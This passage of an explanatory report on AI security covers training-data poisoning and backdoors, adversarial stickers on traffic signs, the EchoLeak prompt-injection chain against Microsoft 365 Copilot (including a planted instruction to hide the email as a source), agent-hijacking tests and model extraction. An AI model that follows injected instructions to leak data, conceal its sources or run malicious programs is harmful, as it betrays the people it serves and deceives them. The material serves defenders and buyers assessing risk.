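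Digital signatures have the same weakness. A signature shows who approved a version of the data and that nobody has changed it since, so it can reveal that an employee or intruder has tampered with the stored files. But a developer who has unknowingly collected a poisoned page will sign it along with the rest of the data.

Provenance records show where each document came from and what happened to it afterwards, but not whether it is poisoned. They are mostly useful after someone finds the first bad document, when the developer can look for others from the same source and work out which models trained on them. Graf and colleagues also suggest using this information beforehand, for instance by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post or by removing comments altogether. That could have kept out the comments in their experiment, but it would also have removed a lot of honest writing.

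Filtering is the only one of these safeguards that examines the text itself, and it would probably catch many of the experiment's own documents, since long runs of random tokens are easy to recognise. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter has little to detect. Filtering is also harder because an attack needs so few documents. If an attacker plants 25,000, a filter that removes 99% of them still leaves 250. The NSA and its partners call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor".

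The 250-document study casts doubt on their suggestion to add clean data during training to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on more than 600,000 clean tokens for every poisoned one and still learned the backdoor. In their other experiment, clean training after the last poisoned document did weaken a backdoor, so the timing of the clean data may matter more than the amount.

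The agencies also recommend trusting web data only when it appears on many sites. This would stop someone who controls a single website, but not someone who posts the same text in thousands of comment sections. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check their data properly not to use web-crawled data sets. The insurer cannot follow that advice if it licenses a general-purpose language model, because the developer has almost certainly trained it on such data.

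According to the guidance, the insurer can ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. A developer could honestly sign this and still supply a model with an undiscovered backdoor. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. If the insurer's assistant has no permission to run commands, a backdoor like theirs cannot install anything, although one that distorts the assistant's answers would still work.

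## Altered traffic signs and other inputs made to fool a model

In an evasion attack, the attacker fools a model with an adversarial example, an input altered to cause a mistake, such as a stop sign with stickers on it. Unlike poisoning, evasion does not require tampering with the model or its training data.

Researchers knew before 2010 that simple spam filters could be evaded, as *Wild Patterns* (2017) recounts. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) gave a general method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they had first presented in 2013. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on defences by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in image classifiers. Traffic signs have since become a favourite test case because many cars now read them by camera.

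### How small changes add up

The attacker looks for the change d that solves

maximise L(f(x + d), y), with the size of d at most ε

Here x is the original input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and y is the right answer, "stop". The model is f, and the loss L measures how wrong its answer is. The limit ε keeps the change small and is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. In tests on images, the limit usually applies to each pixel value separately. With ε = 8/255, no value may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

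Suppose a simple model has 1,000 inputs. It multiplies each by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and outputs "stop" if the total is above zero. A photograph of a stop sign scores 3. An attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.05. No single change is noticeable, and each lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Together, the 1,000 changes lower the score by 5, to −2, so the model no longer outputs "stop".

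Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.16 (0.005 × √1,000). A model can therefore work well despite dirt, rain and camera noise and still fail against an attacker, so testing it on noisy photographs is a poor measure of how well it resists evasion.

Neural networks are nonlinear, but they often behave roughly linearly over small changes to their input. The attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of each input value on the loss, changes the input slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, and repeats.

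A sticker on a real sign changes a small part of the picture by a lot, and it has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. Attackers therefore design it to fool the model on average over many randomly varied pictures of the sign.

### Attacks with and without the weights

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient directly. Otherwise, the attacker can estimate it by changing an input slightly and observing how the score changes. The crudest version of this method takes 1,000 queries to estimate one step against the model with 1,000 inputs, and many more if the system returns only its final answer.

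The attacker can also train a substitute model, design an attack against it, and use that attack on the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task on similar pictures come to rely on similar patterns. In the linear example, suppose a second model's weights are the same size as the first model's and have the same sign on 700 of the 1,000 inputs. The change designed for the first model lowers the second model's score by 700 × 0.005 − 300 × 0.005 = 2. Random noise would have far less effect, so the attack partly transfers, but it fails because the stop sign's score only falls from 3 to 1 and the second model still outputs "stop".

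### Testing altered signs on four commercial cars

Most published attacks on traffic-sign recognition were tested on researchers' own models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a study from the 2025 NDSS security conference, tried existing attacks on four commercial cars. All were hiding attacks, meant to stop the car from recognising a sign. Of the 30 combinations of car and attack, each tested three times, 28 failed and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers.

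Imperfect transfer probably explains part of the difference, since the attackers had not designed their stickers for these cars' models. The researchers suggest that memory is another cause. Many commercial systems remember a sign after recognising it, so a hiding attack has to succeed continuously as the car approaches. If a sticker hides the sign in 95% of camera frames and the car processes 60 frames, the chance of hiding it in all of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The real chance would be higher, because this calculation treats the frames as independent and they are not. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to recognise a sign that isn't there, because one success may be enough, and the 6.67% figure does not measure that kind of attack.

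Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the four cars resisted every attack without it and another was vulnerable despite having it.

The tests also took place in a rooftop car park at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 18 seconds to cover the last 40 metres to a sign, compared with three seconds at 30 mph. The extra time gives the car more chances to recognise the sign, so the attacks might work better at normal speed, though vibration and motion blur might also make them fail. Four cars are too few to show how vulnerable cars are in general, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had earlier reported fooling a commercial car consistently in real driving conditions.

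Other sensors may be easier targets. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) attacked stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two views. Their attack, which needs no machine learning, used simple repeating patterns to make obstacles appear to one commercial camera up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. Half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving framework.

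### Training on attacks

The standard defence is adversarial training. For each batch of training examples, the program searches for the most harmful changes within the limit, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answers on the altered examples. The procedure aims to minimise the average of the largest loss an attacker could cause on each example.

Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under attack. The RobustBench leaderboard measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on three sets of photographs.

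| Test set and limit per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The gap between the last two columns is partly due to better designs among the ordinary models. When Bunzel compared models of the same design, the average loss of accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

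These losses matter because most inputs are not attacks. Even if the best ordinary model got every attacked ImageNet image wrong, the robust model would make more mistakes overall unless attackers had altered more than about 16% of the images. Counting mistakes is too simple for a car, where missing one stop sign can be worse than misreading a hundred parking signs. But a carmaker that adopts a robust model accepts more errors on every journey in exchange for protection against attacks that may never happen.

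More computing power improves robustness only slowly. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 model that reached 74% robust accuracy after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The researchers who trained it predicted that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many.

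### Guarantees against small changes

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because it only approximates the worst change and a better attack may find one it missed. Certified robustness means a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer to a given input. For the linear model, one division gives that size. The absolute values of the weights add up to 100, so changing each input by at most ε moves the score by at most 100ε. A photograph that scores 3 therefore keeps its classification if each input changes by less than 3/100, or 0.03.

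Developers can limit how fast a neural network's class scores change as its input changes. The maximum rate, K, is called the Lipschitz constant. If the highest class score exceeds the second highest by a margin m, the predicted class cannot change within a distance of m / (K√2) from the input, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values. After ordinary training, K is unknown and the provable distance is tiny. Developers therefore build each layer so that K is at most 1, and train the model to produce wide margins.

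Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this method up to 2 billion weights. Their model classified 57.0% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, and for 41.2% its answer was both correct and provably unchanged by any alteration within a distance of 36/255. A version trained for a distance of 1 scored 41.0% and 22.4%.

These percentages are not comparable with those in the table, which are for far larger changes. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, shifting every value by 4/255 moves the image a distance of about 6.1, or 43 times 36/255. Stickers are also well outside the guarantee, since one that shifts just 100 pixel values by half the brightness range moves the image a distance of 5.

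Randomised smoothing is an alternative that works with any model. The system classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and takes the majority answer. With a larger majority, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same under larger changes to the input. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 90% of the copies give one answer while the rest give another, the guarantee covers changes up to a distance of about 0.64. But the guarantee holds only with high probability, and the system has to run the model many times for each input.

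A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a model that confidently misreads a sign will keep misreading it. The software that issues certificates can be wrong too. Brau and colleagues cite an audit of one such program, which had certified a model on 98.4% of a set of handwritten digits even though the auditors could fool the model within the distance certified as safe.

### Why published defences failed

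Researchers usually test a new defence against existing attacks, but attackers can study the defence and then change their method. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that variants of known, simple attacks regularly break defences published at leading conferences. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack and found that most of the original papers had overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points.

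Many of these defences made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the model. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then make changes large enough to alter the rounded values and cause the same mistakes as before.

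Defences against stickers have similar problems. Some look for the abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels that are typical of adversarial patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that an attacker can get past one such defence by making the patch smooth. Defences held up better if they used randomness or relied on properties that a patch needs to work.

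A buyer should therefore ask who tested a model's defence by attacking it, and whether they knew how the defence worked. NIST asks organisations to evaluate security under Measure 2.7, but an organisation could arguably satisfy that measure by testing a defence only against old attacks.

### Whether physical evasion is rare or goes unnoticed

Vassilev and colleagues write that altered images have made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and models misread stop signs as speed limit signs. These cases come from researchers' demonstrations, not from accidents or crimes. Many security specialists doubt that criminals use such methods. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues as saying "Real attackers don't compute gradients". Apruzzese and colleagues also found no concrete evidence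 of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026).

The best evidence comes from a working detector of phishing pages, which people actually attack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes a study of this detector that found small traces of evasion, none of it using published attacks. Criminals do evade models, but apparently by simpler means. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign also has easier options than designing a sticker, such as removing the sign, which would work on human drivers too.

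Low incident counts are weak evidence that attacks are rare, because few people could recognise one. A successful hiding attack leaves a record that looks like an empty road. If the driver notices at all, they will probably brake and blame the car. If investigators recognised one attack in 100, there would still be a 5% chance that they had identified none of 300 attacks. However, the difficulty of recognising attacks is not evidence that they are happening. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) sorts supposedly real-world cases and includes a category for attacks that someone has the means and motive to carry out but that may never have been confirmed.

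In August 2026, a security researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern to confuse Flock's roadside surveillance cameras, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). The cameras could not tell that it was a car, according to the headline of Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026). This was a public demonstration, but people who want to avoid surveillance have a motive to copy it and none to report it.

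On present evidence, physical evasion with computed patterns is probably rare, while crude evasion of spam and phishing filters is routine. The hypothetical insurer could estimate how often manipulated claims get past its own fraud detector by having staff check a random sample of the claims that the model passed, whether or not anyone had complained about them. If they examined 1,000 and found no sign of manipulation, the true rate among passed claims would probably be below 0.3%, provided that the staff can recognise a manipulated claim.

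## Hidden instructions in an email: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could have used it to steal confidential information from a company by sending an employee one email. The flaw allowed an indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an outsider has put in its input. This kind of attack can work even if the model reads the input correctly, whereas an adversarial example makes the model misread it.

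Microsoft published the flaw on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft described it in one sentence, which the database GCVE (2025) reproduces, as an "AI command injection" that allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. Aim Security, the startup that found the flaw, gives the details in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Its researchers had spent about three months studying how Copilot works. An academic case study, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), followed in September.

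### How one email could send out company data

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, drawing on the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats. Only employees can query Copilot, but anyone can put text in an employee's mailbox by sending an email. The attack then worked as follows:

1. The attacker sent a harmless-looking email with no attachment. Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the researchers addressed theirs to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier did not flag them.
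2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and the search retrieved the email along with internal documents. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email that covered many common office topics. Search software often splits long texts into pieces and picks those closest in meaning to the question, so each topic gave the email another chance.
3. Copilot followed the instructions. It chose the most sensitive information in its prompt and wrote it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot normally removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter missed some valid ways of writing them.
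4. The address was for an image. Browsers load images automatically, so displaying Copilot's answer was enough to send the request.
5. The browser would load images only from an approved list of websites, mostly Microsoft's own. One of them, a Teams service, would fetch content from any address it received. It passed the request to the attacker's server, which recorded the address and the secret inside it.

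The email also included an instruction to its reader never to mention the email, so Copilot did not list it as a source. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything. One earlier version had required the employee to click on a link, and another had required them to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. But the employee still had to ask Copilot something, because by Ravia's account a question triggers the search. That account is more precise than the report in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that Copilot read emails in the background.

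The attacker could obtain anything in the prompt, including earlier messages in the chat and whatever the search had retrieved from the employee's files. The employee's question largely determined what the prompt contained, so the attacker did not have free access to the company's network. At the hypothetical insurer, a question about one claim might have exposed that claimant's medical letters but not the rest of the archive.

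### The fix, and whether anyone was harmed

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found further problems in May and completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that this was unusually slow, partly because Microsoft had to work out which of its teams should handle a new kind of flaw. Microsoft did not describe the repair in its public entry. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the overlooked links and embedded images from incoming external content, and customers can reportedly stop it from using outside emails in some contexts.

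Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while NIST rated it at 7.5 in its National Vulnerability Database. Both judged that an attacker needs no account and no action by the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality is high. The scores differ mainly because Microsoft judged that the flaw affected resources beyond Copilot itself, and NIST's analysts did not.

Nobody is known to have been harmed. Microsoft said in its disclosure that no one had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. On 14 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Customers could hardly have checked this themselves, since the attack left so little for an employee to notice. Microsoft was better placed to check because the last request passed through its own Teams service, but it has an obvious interest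 in reporting that no one exploited the flaw.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in use. The only known attack was a test by Aim's researchers, though "weaponized" could suggest a theft. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim advanced the technique by getting past several safeguards in a major product without needing the victim to take any particular action.

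Similar flaws have appeared since. ShadowLeak was an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can browse the web and connect to a Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how an email with visually hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The researchers who discovered the attack reported that it succeeded in all their repeated tests. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the request might never appear in the logs of the victim's browser or employer. In 2026 Microsoft disclosed another leak in Copilot, CVE-2026-42824, which it had also fixed on its own servers. Microsoft classed that flaw as command injection, a broader category than prompt injection.

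### Why models confuse instructions with data

Before a language model produces an answer, software joins the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate the probability of each next token. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give their instructions priority, but the model learns this only as a tendency, so it can still treat a sentence in a retrieved email as an instruction.

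*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this as a new form of an old security problem. Early websites often inserted visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor could type a command in the box meant for a name and have the database run it. Programmers solved the problem by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so the database never runs the name as code.

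Language models have no equivalent, and a strict separation would be hard to define because an assistant has to let documents influence its answers. For example, a claimant may write "please send the payment to my new account". A good summary must include that request, and an employee may want the assistant to act on it, but a thief could write the same sentence.

Ravia calls EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The email's sender had no right to read the company's files, but Copilot was working for an employee who did, and it used that employee's access for the sender's benefit. An ordinary access check would have found nothing wrong. Reddy and Gujral match each step of the attack to existing NIST security controls, such as giving every component the fewest permissions it needs and restricting where information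 can flow. These principles are decades old, but Copilot's designers had to apply them to a component that processes trusted and untrusted text together.

Gruss said that organisations using agents should be "terrified". He had a commercial reason to say this, because his company sells safeguards for agents. But his diagnosis, that agents use "trusted and untrusted data in the same 'thought process'", agrees with CAISI's.

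### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three in the company's files, the attacker's email and the image request. An attacker can use an injected instruction to steal private data only if all three are present, so an organisation can prevent this theft by removing any one, even if the model follows every malicious instruction it reads.

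| What the insurer removes | How it could do so | What an injected instruction could still do | What the insurer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant sees only the letter it is summarising | Distort the summary or misuse the assistant's tools | Answers that compare a letter with the claimant's file |
| Untrusted text | The assistant searches only documents written by staff | Very little, unless staff have copied outside text into them | Help with letters and emails from customers |
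| A way out | The assistant cannot load outside images, open websites or send messages | Distort answers, or change records if it has permission to edit them | Automatic replies and web searches |

The insurer cannot easily separate private data from untrusted text, because every claims letter is both. Each letter contains a customer's private information and may contain instructions planted by that customer or an impostor. If the assistant retrieves letters from ten claimants to answer one question, an instruction in any of them could expose private information from the other nine. Limiting each search to a single claimant's file would prevent that, but an instruction could still expose the insurer's own notes in that file, such as a suspicion of fraud.

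Blocking the routes by which data can leave is probably the least disruptive choice for an assistant that only answers questions, but it is easy to get wrong. Microsoft had filtered outside links and restricted images to approved websites, yet one approved service would contact any address on request. An agent like Deep Research has to browse the web, so the insurer could instead give it no access to private files, or use one agent to search the web and a separate one to read the claims.

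Blocking all outgoing data does not stop hidden instructions from altering the assistant's answers. A claimant's email may still cause the assistant to describe a weak claim as well documented, and a busy employee may approve the claim.

### NIST's tests of agent hijacking

In January 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published tests of agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. It used AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. In each scenario the agent has a legitimate task, such as handling a user's email, and encounters text containing instructions for a malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

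CAISI tested an agent running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models at the time. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the company. As with defences for image models, testing only existing attacks would have badly underestimated the risk.

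CAISI also looked separately at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. On average, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on the first try and 80% after 25 tries. If each task had worked 57% of the time and the tries were independent, success within 25 tries would have been almost certain. The average reached only 80% because some tasks were much harder than others. The theft of large files had a low success rate, while an instruction to download and run a malicious program, which could let the attacker do almost anything on the user's computer, often worked. An organisation therefore learns little from the average unless it also considers the damage each task could do.

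These results are dated, since the model is more than two years old. About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a larger test, in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model.

The competition averaged about 19,000 attempts per model, so even a model that resisted 99.99% of independent attempts would have had an 85% chance of failing at least once. The differences between models are therefore more useful to a buyer than whether each model failed at least once. CAISI found that far more attacks succeeded against some models than others, and that more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, while the reverse was less common. If the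 insurer wants to test a cheaper model, it should include attacks that have worked on the most resistant ones.

### Filters and training

A company can add a filter to an existing product, without redesigning it, to block incoming text that resembles an injected instruction. Ravia explains that developers have few realistic examples for training such filters, and that an injection can use almost any topic, tone or language. EchoLeak's email was especially hard to detect because its instructions could have passed for an ordinary request from one person to another.

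A stricter filter would catch more attacks but would also block more harmless letters. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 letters a day and its filter wrongly flags 0.5% of them. Staff would have to check 50 harmless letters every day and might stop looking carefully long before the first real attack arrived.

Developers can also mark outside text so the model can recognise it. Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping external emails in tags and instructing the model not to follow commands inside them. In 2024, Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested several ways of marking text and reported that these reduced the success rate of injections from more than 50% to below 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Other developers train their models to ignore instructions in retrieved documents. In each case, the model still reads the malicious text, so protection depends on the model ignoring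 the instructions in it.

Even a 2% success rate is useful to an attacker, who can easily send many emails. If an attacker wrote to 1,000 employees and each of them asked a question that retrieved the email, about 20 attacks would succeed. The attacker could also use the results to improve the next email, and attackers who adapt in this way have beaten many published filters. Defenders therefore have to keep testing and updating their defenses. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports this approach.

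Filters are still worth having because they stop crude attacks and force a serious attacker to spend time on each product, as Aim's researchers did with Copilot. But once someone finds an email that gets through, it may work against every company that uses the same product.

### Separating instructions from data: CaMeL

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, a system that assumes the model will sometimes be fooled. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models with different privileges. The first model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never reads outside text. The second reads the outside text and extracts what the program needs, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

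Suppose an employee of the insurer asks the assistant to summarise the latest letter on a claim and email the summary to a colleague, Ana. The first model writes a program that finds the letter, has the second model summarise it, and sends the summary to Ana. If the letter contains an instruction to send the whole claims file to a stranger, the second model may be influenced by it, but it cannot send anything. The first model has already written the program and never receives the instruction.

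The tracking matters when an action depends on the letter's contents. If the employee asks the assistant to reply to the address in the letter, the claimant controls where the reply goes. CaMeL's software would record that the address came from an outsider and check it against the insurer's rules. A rule might let the assistant send an acknowledgement to that address but not another customer's records, or might require the employee's approval first.

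Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the framework that CAISI used. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. This guarantee cannot be compared directly with the results for filters. Hines and colleagues measured how often particular attacks succeeded, whereas CaMeL's guarantee covers every attack that tries to break the stated rules, including new ones, provided that the software and the rules are correct.

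The guarantee does not cover the accuracy of what the second model writes. A malicious letter could still produce a misleading summary, which the program would send to Ana. CaMeL also needs someone to write good rules for every tool. To stop EchoLeak, the rules would have had to treat displaying an image as a way of sending data. Microsoft's designers had thought about images but still overlooked one route. If the rules require approval too often, employees may get used to clicking "yes".

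Some work does not fit a program written in advance. An agent investigating a claim may need to read one document before deciding what to look for next, and an outsider may have written that document. The more freedom the agent has to change its plan, the more influence an injected instruction can have. The insurer could use a CaMeL-like design for routine tasks such as sending letters and updating records, and give a more flexible agent access only to data and systems whose compromise the insurer could tolerate.

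### What NIST's draft taxonomy adds on agents

The 2025 catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues covers the security of agents as part of generative AI. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft successor, Special Publication 2400-102, which concentrates on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. The draft keeps the earlier method of classifying attacks. Its main structural addition is a separate index of attacks on agents, which NIST says lets readers refer to individual attacks precisely.

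Such an index could help organisations that use the AI RMF, because Measure 2.7 covers only the risks that staff thought of under Map. The insurer's staff could check which attacks in the index apply to their assistant when they first describe it. They could also require a supplier to report test results for particular entries, instead of accepting a general statement that the product resists prompt injection.

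Agreeing on terms would not settle how resistant an agent should be to hijacking. CAISI measured hijacking rates of 11% and 81% for the same model, so a supplier could use the right term and still choose the test with the better result. The insurer would also need to ask whether the testers adapted their attacks to the product, how many tries they allowed and what the agent had permission to do. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December 2026 and intends the final taxonomy to inform other standards and practice guides.

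## Copying a model through its public interface

A company that keeps its model's weights secret still has to let customers send inputs and read outputs. An attacker can use those outputs to recover some of the weights or build a working copy of the model, which is called model extraction.

A very simple model can be copied using school algebra. Suppose the hypothetical insurer's fraud detector multiplies each of 1,000 facts about a claim by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and returns the exact score. Someone who submits 1,001 suitably varied claims can solve the resulting equations for the 1,000 weights and the constant. They could then work out privately how to get a false claim past the detector.

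Researchers have also copied small neural networks almost exactly. Their methods do not work on commercial language models, which are far larger and take tokens as input instead of numbers that an attacker can adjust slightly.

### Recovering one layer of OpenAI's models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the last layer of several OpenAI models, with the company's permission. This layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model then converts the scores into probabilities.

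The earlier layers turn the prompt into a hidden vector, which is a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, W, with one row for each token and h columns:

z = W × g

Here g is the hidden vector and z is the list of scores. The vocabulary is much larger than h. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has 32,000 tokens and an h of 4,096. Its 32,000 scores all come from the same 4,096 numbers, so they cannot vary independently. If an attacker stacks many lists of scores into one matrix, the matrix's rank (the number of independent directions in which the lists vary) is at most h.

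In a toy model with five words and h = 2, three prompts might give these scores:

| Word | Row of W | Prompt A, g = (1, 2) | Prompt B, g = (3, 1) | Prompt C, g = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| letter | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| paid | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| late | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| closed | 1, 2 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The attacker sees only the scores, not W or g. Every score for prompt C is twice the score for A plus the score for B. The scores for any fourth prompt would also be some combination of the scores for A and B, so the rank is 2 and the attacker can conclude that h = 2.

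Real scores contain rounding errors, so the combinations are never exact. The attacker therefore calculates the singular values of the matrix, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. In the toy example they are about 22.4, 3.8 and 0. Rounding would turn the zero into a very small number, so the attacker counts the values before the sharp drop. When Carlini and colleagues tested this on six models with published weights, the count was within one of the true h for five. For the smallest version of GPT-2 they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

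The same calculation also recovers W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. For example, doubling the first column of W in the toy model and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave the scores unchanged, so an attacker could not use them to tell the two versions apart.

OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a reference token. They then subtracted the bias to find how each token's original score compared with the reference token's. By repeating this for other tokens, they could reconstruct the full list of scores.

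| OpenAI model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five values of h were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

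The attack recovers only one layer of the model. In the LLaMA example, that layer, W, has about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the model's 7 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the other layers, because the model's calculations there are nonlinear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had. But h gives a clue to a model's total size, which OpenAI had kept secret.

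After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The researchers suggested, as one possible defense, preventing customers from using a bias and log probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack would still be possible, because an attacker could raise a token's bias until the model chose that token, then infer the token's score from the bias required.

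### Training a rival on Claude's answers

A competitor can get some of a model's abilities without recovering any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a typical case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. The original form of distillation used the teacher's probabilities for every token, but this version needs only the teacher's text output.

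Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence cited by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
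| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use and computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

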